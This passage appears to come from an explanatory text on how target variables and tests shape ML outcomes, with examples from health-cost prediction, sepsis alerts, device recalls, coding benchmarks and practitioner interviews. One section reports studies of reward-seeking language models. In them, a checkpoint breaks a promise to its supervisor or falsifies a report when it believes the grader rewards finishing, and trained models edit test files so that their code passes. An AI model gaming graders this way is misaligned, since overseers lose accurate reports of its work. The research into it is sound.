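The algorithm does well when tested against cost but badly when tested against illness. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and white patients cost $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure and diabetes than white patients with the same score.

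Both results hold because health systems spent about $1,801 less per year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. The invented insurer in the previous section had the same problem. Everyone in the study was insured, so lack of insurance cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including transport, work and childcare, and distrust of doctors, but their data do not separate them.

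They then simulated a programme without the disparity. They replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, and stopped when the patients on either side of that cutoff were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation relied on how ill each patient turned out to be, which no algorithm can know in advance. The 46.5% therefore measures the disparity, and a better algorithm would probably not reach it.

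A second experiment gives a more realistic idea of what a different target could achieve. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models, which differed only in their target variable, on a random two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. The table shows the share of each outcome that came from the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Target variable | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among the top 3% |
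|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding the outcome it had learned to predict, but by at most about four and a half percentage points. The share of Black patients, however, nearly doubled. A team that compared the models only on overall performance could have thought the choice of target mattered little.

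Doctors at the hospital could have corrected some of this, since they made the final decision about most patients. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made the share 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

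After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, the company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then kept the data and training process but changed the target to an index that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to use these results in a later version of the product. In the month the study appeared, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm. They asked the company to stop using the algorithm unless it could show that the algorithm did not discriminate.

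The 84% comes from stored records, so it does not show whether anyone's health improved. The study also assumes that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme. Its main measure of illness, the number of recorded conditions, is a proxy too. If Black patients see doctors less often, the true gap may be larger than the recorded one.

### Models that differ only by chance

A team can also get different systems without changing the target, the data or the test. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained the same kinds of model many times and changed little more than the random seed, the number that determines a model's starting values and the order of its training data. The resulting models scored almost the same on the usual held-out test, but their scores varied much more on *stress tests*,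 which check for a particular weakness. For example, versions of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs differed more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data.

They called this problem *underspecification*, meaning that the training data and the metric do not determine which of many equally high-scoring models the team will get. Suppose that two versions of the hospital alarm each catch 80% of transfers. One relies mainly on blood pressure, and the other on how often doctors order blood tests. As long as doctors order more tests for patients they are worried about, the two will do equally well. But in a hospital that tests everyone each morning, the second version may be useless.

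New cases of the same kind would expose a version that had merely been lucky, but they would not separate the two alarms, because both really do catch 80% of such cases. The team needs cases in which blood pressure and test orders give conflicting signals, and someone has to think of that before collecting the data. The choice of stress test also matters, since a large spread on blurred photographs, for example, is a concern only if clinics will use them.

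### Language models and their graders

Developers of language models face a similar difficulty in reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model might get a high score because it does what the developer wants or because it works out what the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, both kinds of model behave the same way.

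In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, co-author Meinke (2026) distinguishes this from *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. A well-known boat-racing program that spun in circles to collect points was reward hacking but not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of a reward. A model that decides against cheating on a coding task because a grader would probably catch it is reward-seeking, even though its answer is exactly what the developer wanted.

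To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader. They made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and training manuals. One copy read that the grader preferred one way of writing a Python list and users preferred another, while the other copy read the reverse. Neither set of documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks.

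Let *R*(grader likes *f*, users dislike *f*) be how often the first copy used style *f*. The measure of reward-seeking is

gap = *R*(grader likes *f*, users dislike *f*) − *R*(grader dislikes *f*, users like *f*).

If the first copy used the style 90% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of about zero, and one that sided with users would have a negative gap. The documents had to describe somebody else whose preference conflicted with the grader's, because models that read about only one preference tended to assume that everyone shared it. For most comparisons, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds, since a rate close to 0% or 100% has little room to move.

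The researchers first tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, partly because the original model already leaned towards the grader. Even so, the method seems more reliable for comparing related models than for judging one model alone.

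The main experiment used four checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in training, from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three coding styles, six pairs of authorities and both directions. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew as RL went on, though the increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. The gaps between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law changed much less. This is evidence against the explanation that later checkpoints merely absorbed the documents better, which should have widened those gaps too.

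They also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could not finish the work without it. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time after reading documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% after reading that it rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did after reading that the grader rewarded finishing. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify a report, gave a similar pattern. A developer who tested honesty only where the model expected it to be rewarded would have got a misleadingly good result.

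Another comparison involved a change in the reward. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, on coding tasks that rewarded any solution that passed the tests. Both learned to edit the test files. On one coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the trained version, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Some of the increase may have come from RL in general, because the comparison did not include models that had received as much RL on tasks they could not cheat on.

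Højmark and colleagues' evidence on how reward-seeking grows comes from a single RL run, and most of their tasks were short. They also had to adjust the documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. If the method finds no reward-seeking in a new model, the model may not be reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs enough to affect its behavior.

### Why rewarded traits spread

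RL works a little like natural selection. A behaviour that earns more reward than the alternatives becomes more common, and how quickly it spreads depends on how common it was at the start and how much more reward it earns. In the simplest equation for this process, each round of training multiplies the odds of the behaviour by a constant. If the constant is 1.01, a behaviour that starts in 1% of answers will reach half of them after about 460 rounds. One that starts in 0.01% of answers, a hundred times rarer, will take only about twice as long, or 930 rounds. A test of a few hundred answers before RL would probably miss the rarer behaviour.

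*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes how a language model was developed, uses a related equation. The developers found that they could predict how a behaviour would change during RL from how common it was beforehand and how much advantage the reward gave it. They fitted the equation's learning constant to one run and compared its predictions with 318 runs. They then changed the reward and filtered the data to suppress habits such as unnecessary formatting. These habits are easy to recognise and count, which is harder to do with a model's reasons for being honest.

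Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general framework called trait selection decomposition. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it on several RL pipelines. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to explore one possible pressure, training variety. In the model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and with enough variety it can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start.

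Suppose that training covers 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one of them earns extra reward in about 1% of the training, while working out what the grader rewards may help with all 100. This is a problem for developers, who usually add more varied examples when a model has learned the wrong lesson. Doing so should help against a trick that fails on the new tasks, but it may not reduce reward-seeking, and may even encourage it, if the grader still rewards what the developer wants on every task.

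### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

For coding agents, researchers can change the test while keeping the system's output the same. The popular benchmark SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source software projects. An agent writes a patch (a proposed change to the code) for each problem, and the patch is scored by automatic tests. In practice, a project's maintainers decide whether to accept a patch, and they consider more than whether it passes the tests.

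METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the two standards. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 patches for 95 problems, written by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years before. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They would have accepted only 68% of the human patches.

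METR used that 68% to allow for inconsistent reviewing. If maintainers would accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50% (34/68). After this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the patches than when the automatic tests did, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good patches by models as often as good patches by people. If some maintainers recognised the old human patches, the 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too wide.

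The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style. But they also found patches that had not fixed the problem or had broken other code, so the tests had missed faults that any user would care about. The tests also missed some improvement, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on only about three more of the 95 problems than Claude Opus 4 did, while the maintainers saw better code quality.

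Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that developers write tests to check their own patches, and such tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR checked 27 problems for this and found it in one. With so small a sample, the true rate could be as high as 19%, though METR's results changed little when it corrected for the rate it found.

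It is less clear whether the gap is growing. The models' adjusted scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than those from the tests, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference.

An earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), used 18 real tasks from two large projects. METR's own staff checked the agents' work for problems with function, tests, documentation, formatting and general quality. The agents often wrote working code that a project could not use without further changes. The tasks were much larger than those in the 2026 study (the original human changes averaged more than 500 lines, compared with about 17), so the two results do not show how much agents improved in between.

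Coding agents have improved a great deal since the newest model in either study, so the gap could be smaller now. The agents also had only one attempt at each patch, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments. METR thinks better instructions and a chance to revise might fix many of the faults. The studies are therefore better evidence about what a test score means than about what agents can do.

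### Cause, and results on other systems

The strength of the evidence about cause depends on what else changed. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained their three models, they changed only the target, so the target must account for the different mix of patients. Højmark and colleagues have similarly good evidence that changing a model's beliefs about its grader changed its behaviour. Their evidence that RL made this effect grow is weaker, because a model's abilities and the length of its reasoning also change during RL. They examined several such explanations and found none that fitted well. METR's comparison shows that two tests of the same patches give different results, but it cannot show that training on automatic tests made the code worse, because METR did not train any agents on a different reward.

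A well-established cause may have a larger or smaller effect in another setting. The bias in the health algorithm depended on how much less care Black patients received than equally ill white patients. In a health system with a smaller difference in access, switching the target from cost to illness would have a smaller effect. The coding gap depends on how thorough a project's tests are and how demanding its maintainers are. In METR's study, the gap was about 18 points for one project and 23 for another.

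Attempts to repeat the RL experiments have had mixed results. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied Højmark and colleagues' method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. The method may not have changed Olmo's beliefs enough, or Olmo's RL may have differed from o3's in an important way.

In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce an OpenAI result in which rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved a model's behaviour more widely. The method worked on gpt-oss-20b, but the effect was much weaker on other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data were not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

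A team will usually have to compare targets on its own system to learn how much its choice of target matters. Training a second model on a different target takes fairly little extra work if the data already include that target. Obermeyer and colleagues could do this because the hospital had kept diagnoses and laboratory results as well as bills.

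## Interviews on how teams choose what to measure

In the experiments above, researchers could try several targets and tests on the same system. A working team usually has to settle on one, often before anyone knows whether the project will succeed. Outsiders seldom hear how the team chose, so researchers have mostly had to interview developers or work alongside them to find out.

### Five criteria for a target

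For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan and colleagues interviewed 15 data scientists in late 2023, eight in education and seven in healthcare. Each described a past project and then worked through an invented one, picking a target variable from a list and reconsidering the choice after seeing how well a model could predict each option.

The data scientists weighed five criteria. *Validity* is whether the target measures the construct, and *predictability* is whether a model can predict the target accurately enough. *Simplicity* matters because colleagues have to understand and maintain the system. One participant gave up a statistical model of student "engagement" because engineers and product managers distrusted it when it contradicted their beliefs about new features. *Portability* is whether the same definition will work in other schools or clinics. The last criterion is *resources*;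 one participant needed more reading scores but didn't want to ask schools for extra tests, because testing takes time away from lessons.

Participants often compromised on validity. Several had a firm cut-off for predictability. One went ahead only if the model reached an AUROC of 0.7, meaning it ranked a random positive case above a random negative one at least 70% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Validity has no such single number, and participants tolerated flaws in it if the target was cheap or simple and the stakes seemed low. Guerdan and colleagues call the gradual lowering of a standard over several rounds of changes *standard erosion*, and they found signs of it in several projects.

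When a target failed on one of the criteria, the data scientists used five strategies to repair it.

| Strategy | What the team does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Piggybacking | Copies a target or metric from earlier work | Predict whether a student's college grade average will exceed 3.0, because other admissions projects did |
| Composing | Combines several outcomes | Define "academic work ethic" as the gap between a student's grades and the grades their test scores predict |
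| Swapping | Replaces the target with another | Predict kidney disease instead of heart disease |
| Bridging | Uses a cheap measure and checks it against a better one that exists for only a few cases | Estimate reading ability from one early lesson, and check the estimates against the available test scores |
| Refining | Adjusts the definition of the same target | Revise the rules for labelling pet diseases with a vet, 20 to 30 times |

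The swap in the table came from a project on complications of diabetes. The researcher began with heart disease, found it hard to predict, and switched to kidney function, which was closely related to the laboratory measurements in the data. But some of those measurements were close to the definition of the new target, so a good score might mean only that the model was repeating its inputs. The researcher accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a new prediction method, and said they would worry more if the model were used in a clinic. The team behind the hospital alarm could improve its score in the same way, by predicting low blood pressure in the next hour instead of transfers. The model would do well because current blood pressure is already an input, but nurses would learn little from it that they couldn't see on the monitor.

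Another participant's team was building a program to mark school essays from one to six. It copied an existing metric, quadratic weighted kappa, which is the most common measure of agreement with human markers. The version that did best on this metric almost never awarded a six, and some students submitted an essay 30 to 60 times trying to get one. The team then changed to a metric that gave up some accuracy so that students had a chance of full marks.

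One participant stopped a project after finding a fault they saw no way to repair. Their model was meant to flag patients in a general clinic who might have coeliac disease, and it predicted test results well. But doctors had ordered the test only for patients who already seemed ill, so the results gave little information about the clinic's other patients. The participant later learned of a method from biostatistics that suited this kind of data.

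### One company's changing target

In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe how a target changed during one project. One of them spent six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company, on a team of eight to eleven people, and conducted more than 50 interviews there.

A subsidiary, called CarCorp in the paper, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. The project manager wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Staff disagreed about what quality meant, but settled on whether a particular dealer was likely to finance the person. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had financed, so the team had too little data to predict this.

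The team turned to credit scores instead. According to market research and word of mouth, a score above 500 made approval much more likely, so the team tried to predict whether a person's score was above that cut-off. CarCorp had scores for only about 10% of its leads, and only as ranges. Many were in the 476–525 range, which included the cut-off, and the best models could separate people above it from those below only slightly better than a coin toss. Free tax data did not help. The team considered buying commercial data, but couldn't tell whether it would be useful without buying it first. Two months later the company halted the project.

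The two targets would have affected borrowers differently. Under the original plan, CarCorp might have matched someone with a score of 480 to a dealer who had lent to similar people. Under the second, it would not have recommended that person to anyone. But a model trained on dealers' past decisions could have copied their prejudices. Passi and Barocas report that the staff never explicitly debated such questions, and that cost and available data shaped the choice far more. If the project had succeeded, a test of the model's accuracy at the 500 mark could not have shown whether dealers were getting better leads.

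The study covers one company, though Passi and Barocas saw similar changes in its other projects.

### Data problems that appear late

Collecting new data for the purpose does not prevent every problem. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who worked on high-stakes uses such as healthcare, farming and wildlife protection. Although 74% had collected data from scratch, 92% had experienced at least one *data cascade*, in which an early problem with data causes further trouble at later stages, and 45% had experienced two or more.

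| Source of the cascade | Share of practitioners | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Messy conditions in the physical world | 54.7% | Wind and rain moved the cameras of a system for detecting traffic violations |
| Too little knowledge of the field | 43.4% | A model of poaching sites learned from records that omitted most attacks |
| Conflicting incentives | 32.1% | Field workers left a GPS app recording every hour instead of every five minutes |
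| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | A robotics team lost four months of data after collaborators changed its format |

Problems from the physical world took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always appeared after the system was in use. In the poaching project, patrollers told the developers that the predicted locations were wrong. Records held back for testing would have been missing the same attacks as the training records. Sambasivan and colleagues found that practitioners relied largely on metrics such as accuracy and F1, which reveal problems like this too late.

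The 92% figure comes from practitioners' own accounts and covers cascades ranging from wasted effort to harm to the people a system was supposed to help, so it is not a failure rate. The researchers also deliberately recruited people working in difficult fields, where data are scarce.

### Teams that build on language models

A team that builds a product on somebody else's language model often starts with no labelled data and has to decide what a good answer is and write its own test cases. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who did such work in early 2025, at organisations from tiny start-ups to very large companies.

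Developers and designers usually judge the product themselves first. Twelve participants described "vibe checks", in which they tried the product to see whether its answers seemed right. Some later turned their reactions into written criteria. Fifteen brought in specialists, such as lawyers to check legal answers, and 17 collected feedback from users. Thirteen used automatic tests, but general benchmarks were of little use for their products. Some teams released products without evaluating them.

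Teams tend to drop whatever is hard to measure. At one company, designers, managers and engineers discovered that they meant different things by evaluation. Relevance seemed too difficult to measure, and they settled on *groundedness* (whether an answer is supported by the customer's documents) because product managers understood it and colleagues objected to it least. But a grounded answer can still be unhelpful, as when a nurse asks for a child's dose and the chatbot correctly quotes the adult dose from the hospital's manual. The company also had no acceptance threshold for its success metric. When the participant asked what the company would do about a groundedness score of 0.5, or whether it would ever withdraw the product, nobody would answer.

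Another participant's team chose F1 because the team wanted one number to show to people who might not know what F1 was. F1 failed both of Van Calster and colleagues' criteria.

Of the 19 participants, 17 had trouble turning results into improvements. A low score may come from the instructions to the model, the search that finds documents for it, or the model itself, and the team can't tell which from the score alone. Findings that arrive late are especially easy to ignore. One participant described colleagues who released a product with known faults and promised to deal with them later.

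Surveys suggest that informal evaluation is common. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu et al., 2026) surveyed 27 companies with AI products. About 70% left testing to developers as a side task, 26% had no explicit evaluation criteria, and 63% had little confidence that model updates improved their products. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) studied AI agents already in use or on trial. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no set of test tasks with expected answers and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions. In the paper's separate survey, 74% of the 31 people who answered a question about evaluation methods relied on human checks.

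Ease of measurement may also influence what teams build. In the same survey, 80% of respondents said they had built their agent to raise productivity, but only 12% mentioned reducing risk. Pan and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a team can time a task immediately but may have to wait a long time to see whether risk has fallen. Alternatively, people may want productivity more, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations. Pan and colleagues caution against treating their percentages as fixed estimates, since they recruited partly through their own networks and the field was changing quickly.

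### Planned or improvised measurement

Social scientists traditionally define a construct, then design a way to measure it, then collect data. Some AI researchers want teams to work more like this. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) calls for protocols to check whether a target is valid while the team is still formulating the problem. Others propose *pre-registration*, which would commit a team to its target before it trains a model. The diabetes and car-loan projects show why this might help. Both teams moved to a target that was easier to predict or had more data, and nothing in that process ensured that the new target was closer to what they cared about.

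Guerdan and colleagues reply that teams can rarely get data to suit a definition and must make do with what exists (*bricolage*, in French). They also argue that people discover good targets by handling the data, and that pre-registration would prevent this. The pet-disease project is good evidence for their view. Vets could recognise a diabetic dog but could not state a rule for finding one in the records, so nobody could have written the definition in advance. The data scientist had to propose rules, look at the animals those rules misclassified, and try again.

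Their other cases are weaker evidence that improvising leads to better targets. The participant who estimated reading ability from an early lesson was pleased with the result, but said that with unlimited data the team would have used test scores. The "work ethic" score matched later graduation rates, and its inventor noticed that students with poor scores were more willing to copy homework. These results are encouraging, but nobody compared the score with a measure designed for the purpose.

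Guerdan and colleagues suggest that a team set a minimum standard for each criterion at the start, after which it can change the target as long as the new one meets every standard. Van der Maden and colleagues recommend planning evaluation from the outset and revising the criteria along the way. This seems better than fixing the target or leaving everything open, but it depends on a validity standard that somebody can check. The hospital team could, for example, require any target to agree with clinicians' judgments on at least 90% of a sample of charts that includes enough patients who deteriorated. If the only firm minimum is an AUROC of 0.7, the team will probably protect predictability and neglect validity.

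Interviews cannot show how often either approach leads to a bad target. One of Guerdan and colleagues' 15 participants described abandoning a project because of a fault in how it was formulated. The researchers recruited participants through professional networks, and even with a random sample of 15, the true share of practitioners with such an experience could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 32%. More interviews would narrow that range, but people can report only the faults they noticed. A team that missed the fault might have released the coeliac model and described it as a success.

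None of these studies measured how often a poor choice of measure harmed patients, students or borrowers. To estimate that, researchers would have to select systems without knowing how well they had worked, assess the construct with a measure the developers had not used, and track outcomes for the people affected.

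## Studies of systems in use

After a system is released, outside researchers can judge it by a measure its developer did not choose and follow what happens to the people it affects. Some of the most detailed studies come from hospitals, which keep records of patients' later illnesses.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. More than half of US hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every few minutes and can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported that the model ranked patients with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83; guessing would give 0.5.

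*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports that the model had an AUROC of only 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The following table is based on the paper's counts for a cut-off score of 6.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
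| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Of the 843 cases it caught, 183 had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would therefore have had to check about 38 flagged patients (6,971/183) to find one whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures probably comes from the target variable. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Hospitals differ in how they bill, and clinicians miss some cases. The Michigan team instead used criteria close to those of US health agencies, and left out scores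 that came after a clinician had acted. Singh thought Epic's definition was not the one that matters to patients, but he did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites another study that judged the same model by diagnosis codes and got 0.83, the top of Epic's range. That study's patients were different, so the definition may not explain the whole gap.

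Epic told Tech Brew (2021) that the researchers' scenario left out the validation and tuning that hospitals need to do before deployment. Tuning might have improved the balance between missed cases and false alarms. But this version had fixed coefficients, so a hospital could change the cut-off but not how the model ranked its patients. Changing the cut-off would not have changed the AUROC, which depends only on that ranking.

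A later Michigan study of 77,000 adults compared the same model's scores from different parts of a hospital stay. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers included scores from the whole stay. This fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, close to a coin toss, when they used only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture (a test for infection in the blood). The model's inputs included antibiotics, so it could do well by using signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis. A test on stored records would have counted this as success unless the testers had kept the time of every order and used it.

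Performance also varied between hospitals. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients, who are also the most likely to get it.

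### The second version of the model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It changed the target to Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that combines signs of a suspected infection with signs of organ failure, and it lets each hospital retrain the model on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 visits to four American health systems. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and the new one's from 0.82 to 0.92. When the study counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version's figures were about 0.02 lower. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

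The new version still needs local testing, because the cut-off that caught 60% of cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available. This excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour, who made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If those patients count as missed, the model's sensitivity there falls from 60% to about 42% (0.60 × 0.70).

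Dutta and colleagues ran the new version silently at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group, so staff never saw the scores. They compared three official definitions of sepsis on the same 198,494 visits. Depending on the definition, the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94. The mix of patients affected the AUROC even more. Under Sepsis-3, it was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. About two-thirds of all visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. Hardly any of them had sepsis, and a model can easily give most of them low scores.

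In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) question the usual way of testing such models, which gives each hospital stay a single score. They first used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never had it, the highest score of the whole stay. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for each correct one. A nurse who gets an alert cannot know which score will turn out to be the highest, and needs to know whether the patient is likely to develop sepsis soon. When the researchers instead tested scores throughout each stay against whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each correct one.

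| Study | Version | Visits | AUROC per visit | Cases caught | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Otles and colleagues | First | 38,455 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | Second, retrained locally | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Second, retrained locally | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Second, not retrained | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

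The last three rows use Sepsis-3. The new version ranks patients much better, but most of its alerts are still false. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend muting repeat alerts to spare staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later alerts that would have come shortly before sepsis began. A hospital that plans to mute alerts should therefore test the model with the mute on.

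### Recalls of AI medical devices

A maker that discovers a fault in a medical device after release may have to recall the device. Nearly all AI devices in the United States reach the market through a route called 510(k), which does not require the maker to test the device on new patients first.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI-enabled devices with the FDA's recall records. Manufacturers had issued 182 recalls covering 60 of the devices (6.3%), and 109 of those recalls were for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

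The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after Lee and colleagues adjusted for company type, medical specialty and clearance period. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. The companies may also have more customers to notice faults. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

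A later analysis suggests a weaker link between validation and recalls. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled. Devices without a clinical study were recalled three times as often as those with one (7.8% versus 2.6%). But after adjusting for other differences, they estimated that a typical device with no reported safety problems had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and a 3.7% chance with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely.

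Device type may explain part of the raw difference. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 12% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2% of standalone programs. The adjustment may also have removed part of the effect that the researchers wanted to measure, because it controlled for problems that users reported after release, and poor validation may cause those problems. Clinical validation plausibly prevents some recalls, but these data can't show how many.

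Even when a device has a reported clinical study, that study may not have tested much. According to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a clinical study, but details of the study design were reported for only four of the 13, and results by age for only two.

Counts of recalls also leave out faults that nobody notices. Doctors can easily see that an alert was false, but they have no reason to suspect a fault when no alert sounds. The Michigan team found the 1,709 missed sepsis cases only by going back through the records of patients the model had not flagged.

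### The Swedish mammography trial

The recall studies can only compare devices whose makers chose whether to test them. A randomised trial gives better evidence of what a system does, especially if the researchers choose the *endpoint*, the outcome they will compare, before they see any results.

MASAI, a trial of AI in breast cancer screening, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram (breast X-ray), as is standard. In the other group, an AI program's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the images, and the program marked suspicious areas for them.

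The researchers could count fairly early how many cancers screening had found, because doctors promptly examine women whose mammograms look suspicious. Healthcare in Europe's *Trial results surpass expectations* reports 338 cancers found with AI and 262 without, an increase of 29%. Radiologists using AI also had 44% less reading to do. But some of the extra cancers might have grown so slowly that the next screening would have found them in time, or they would never have caused harm. The early count also could not show how many cancers each method had missed.

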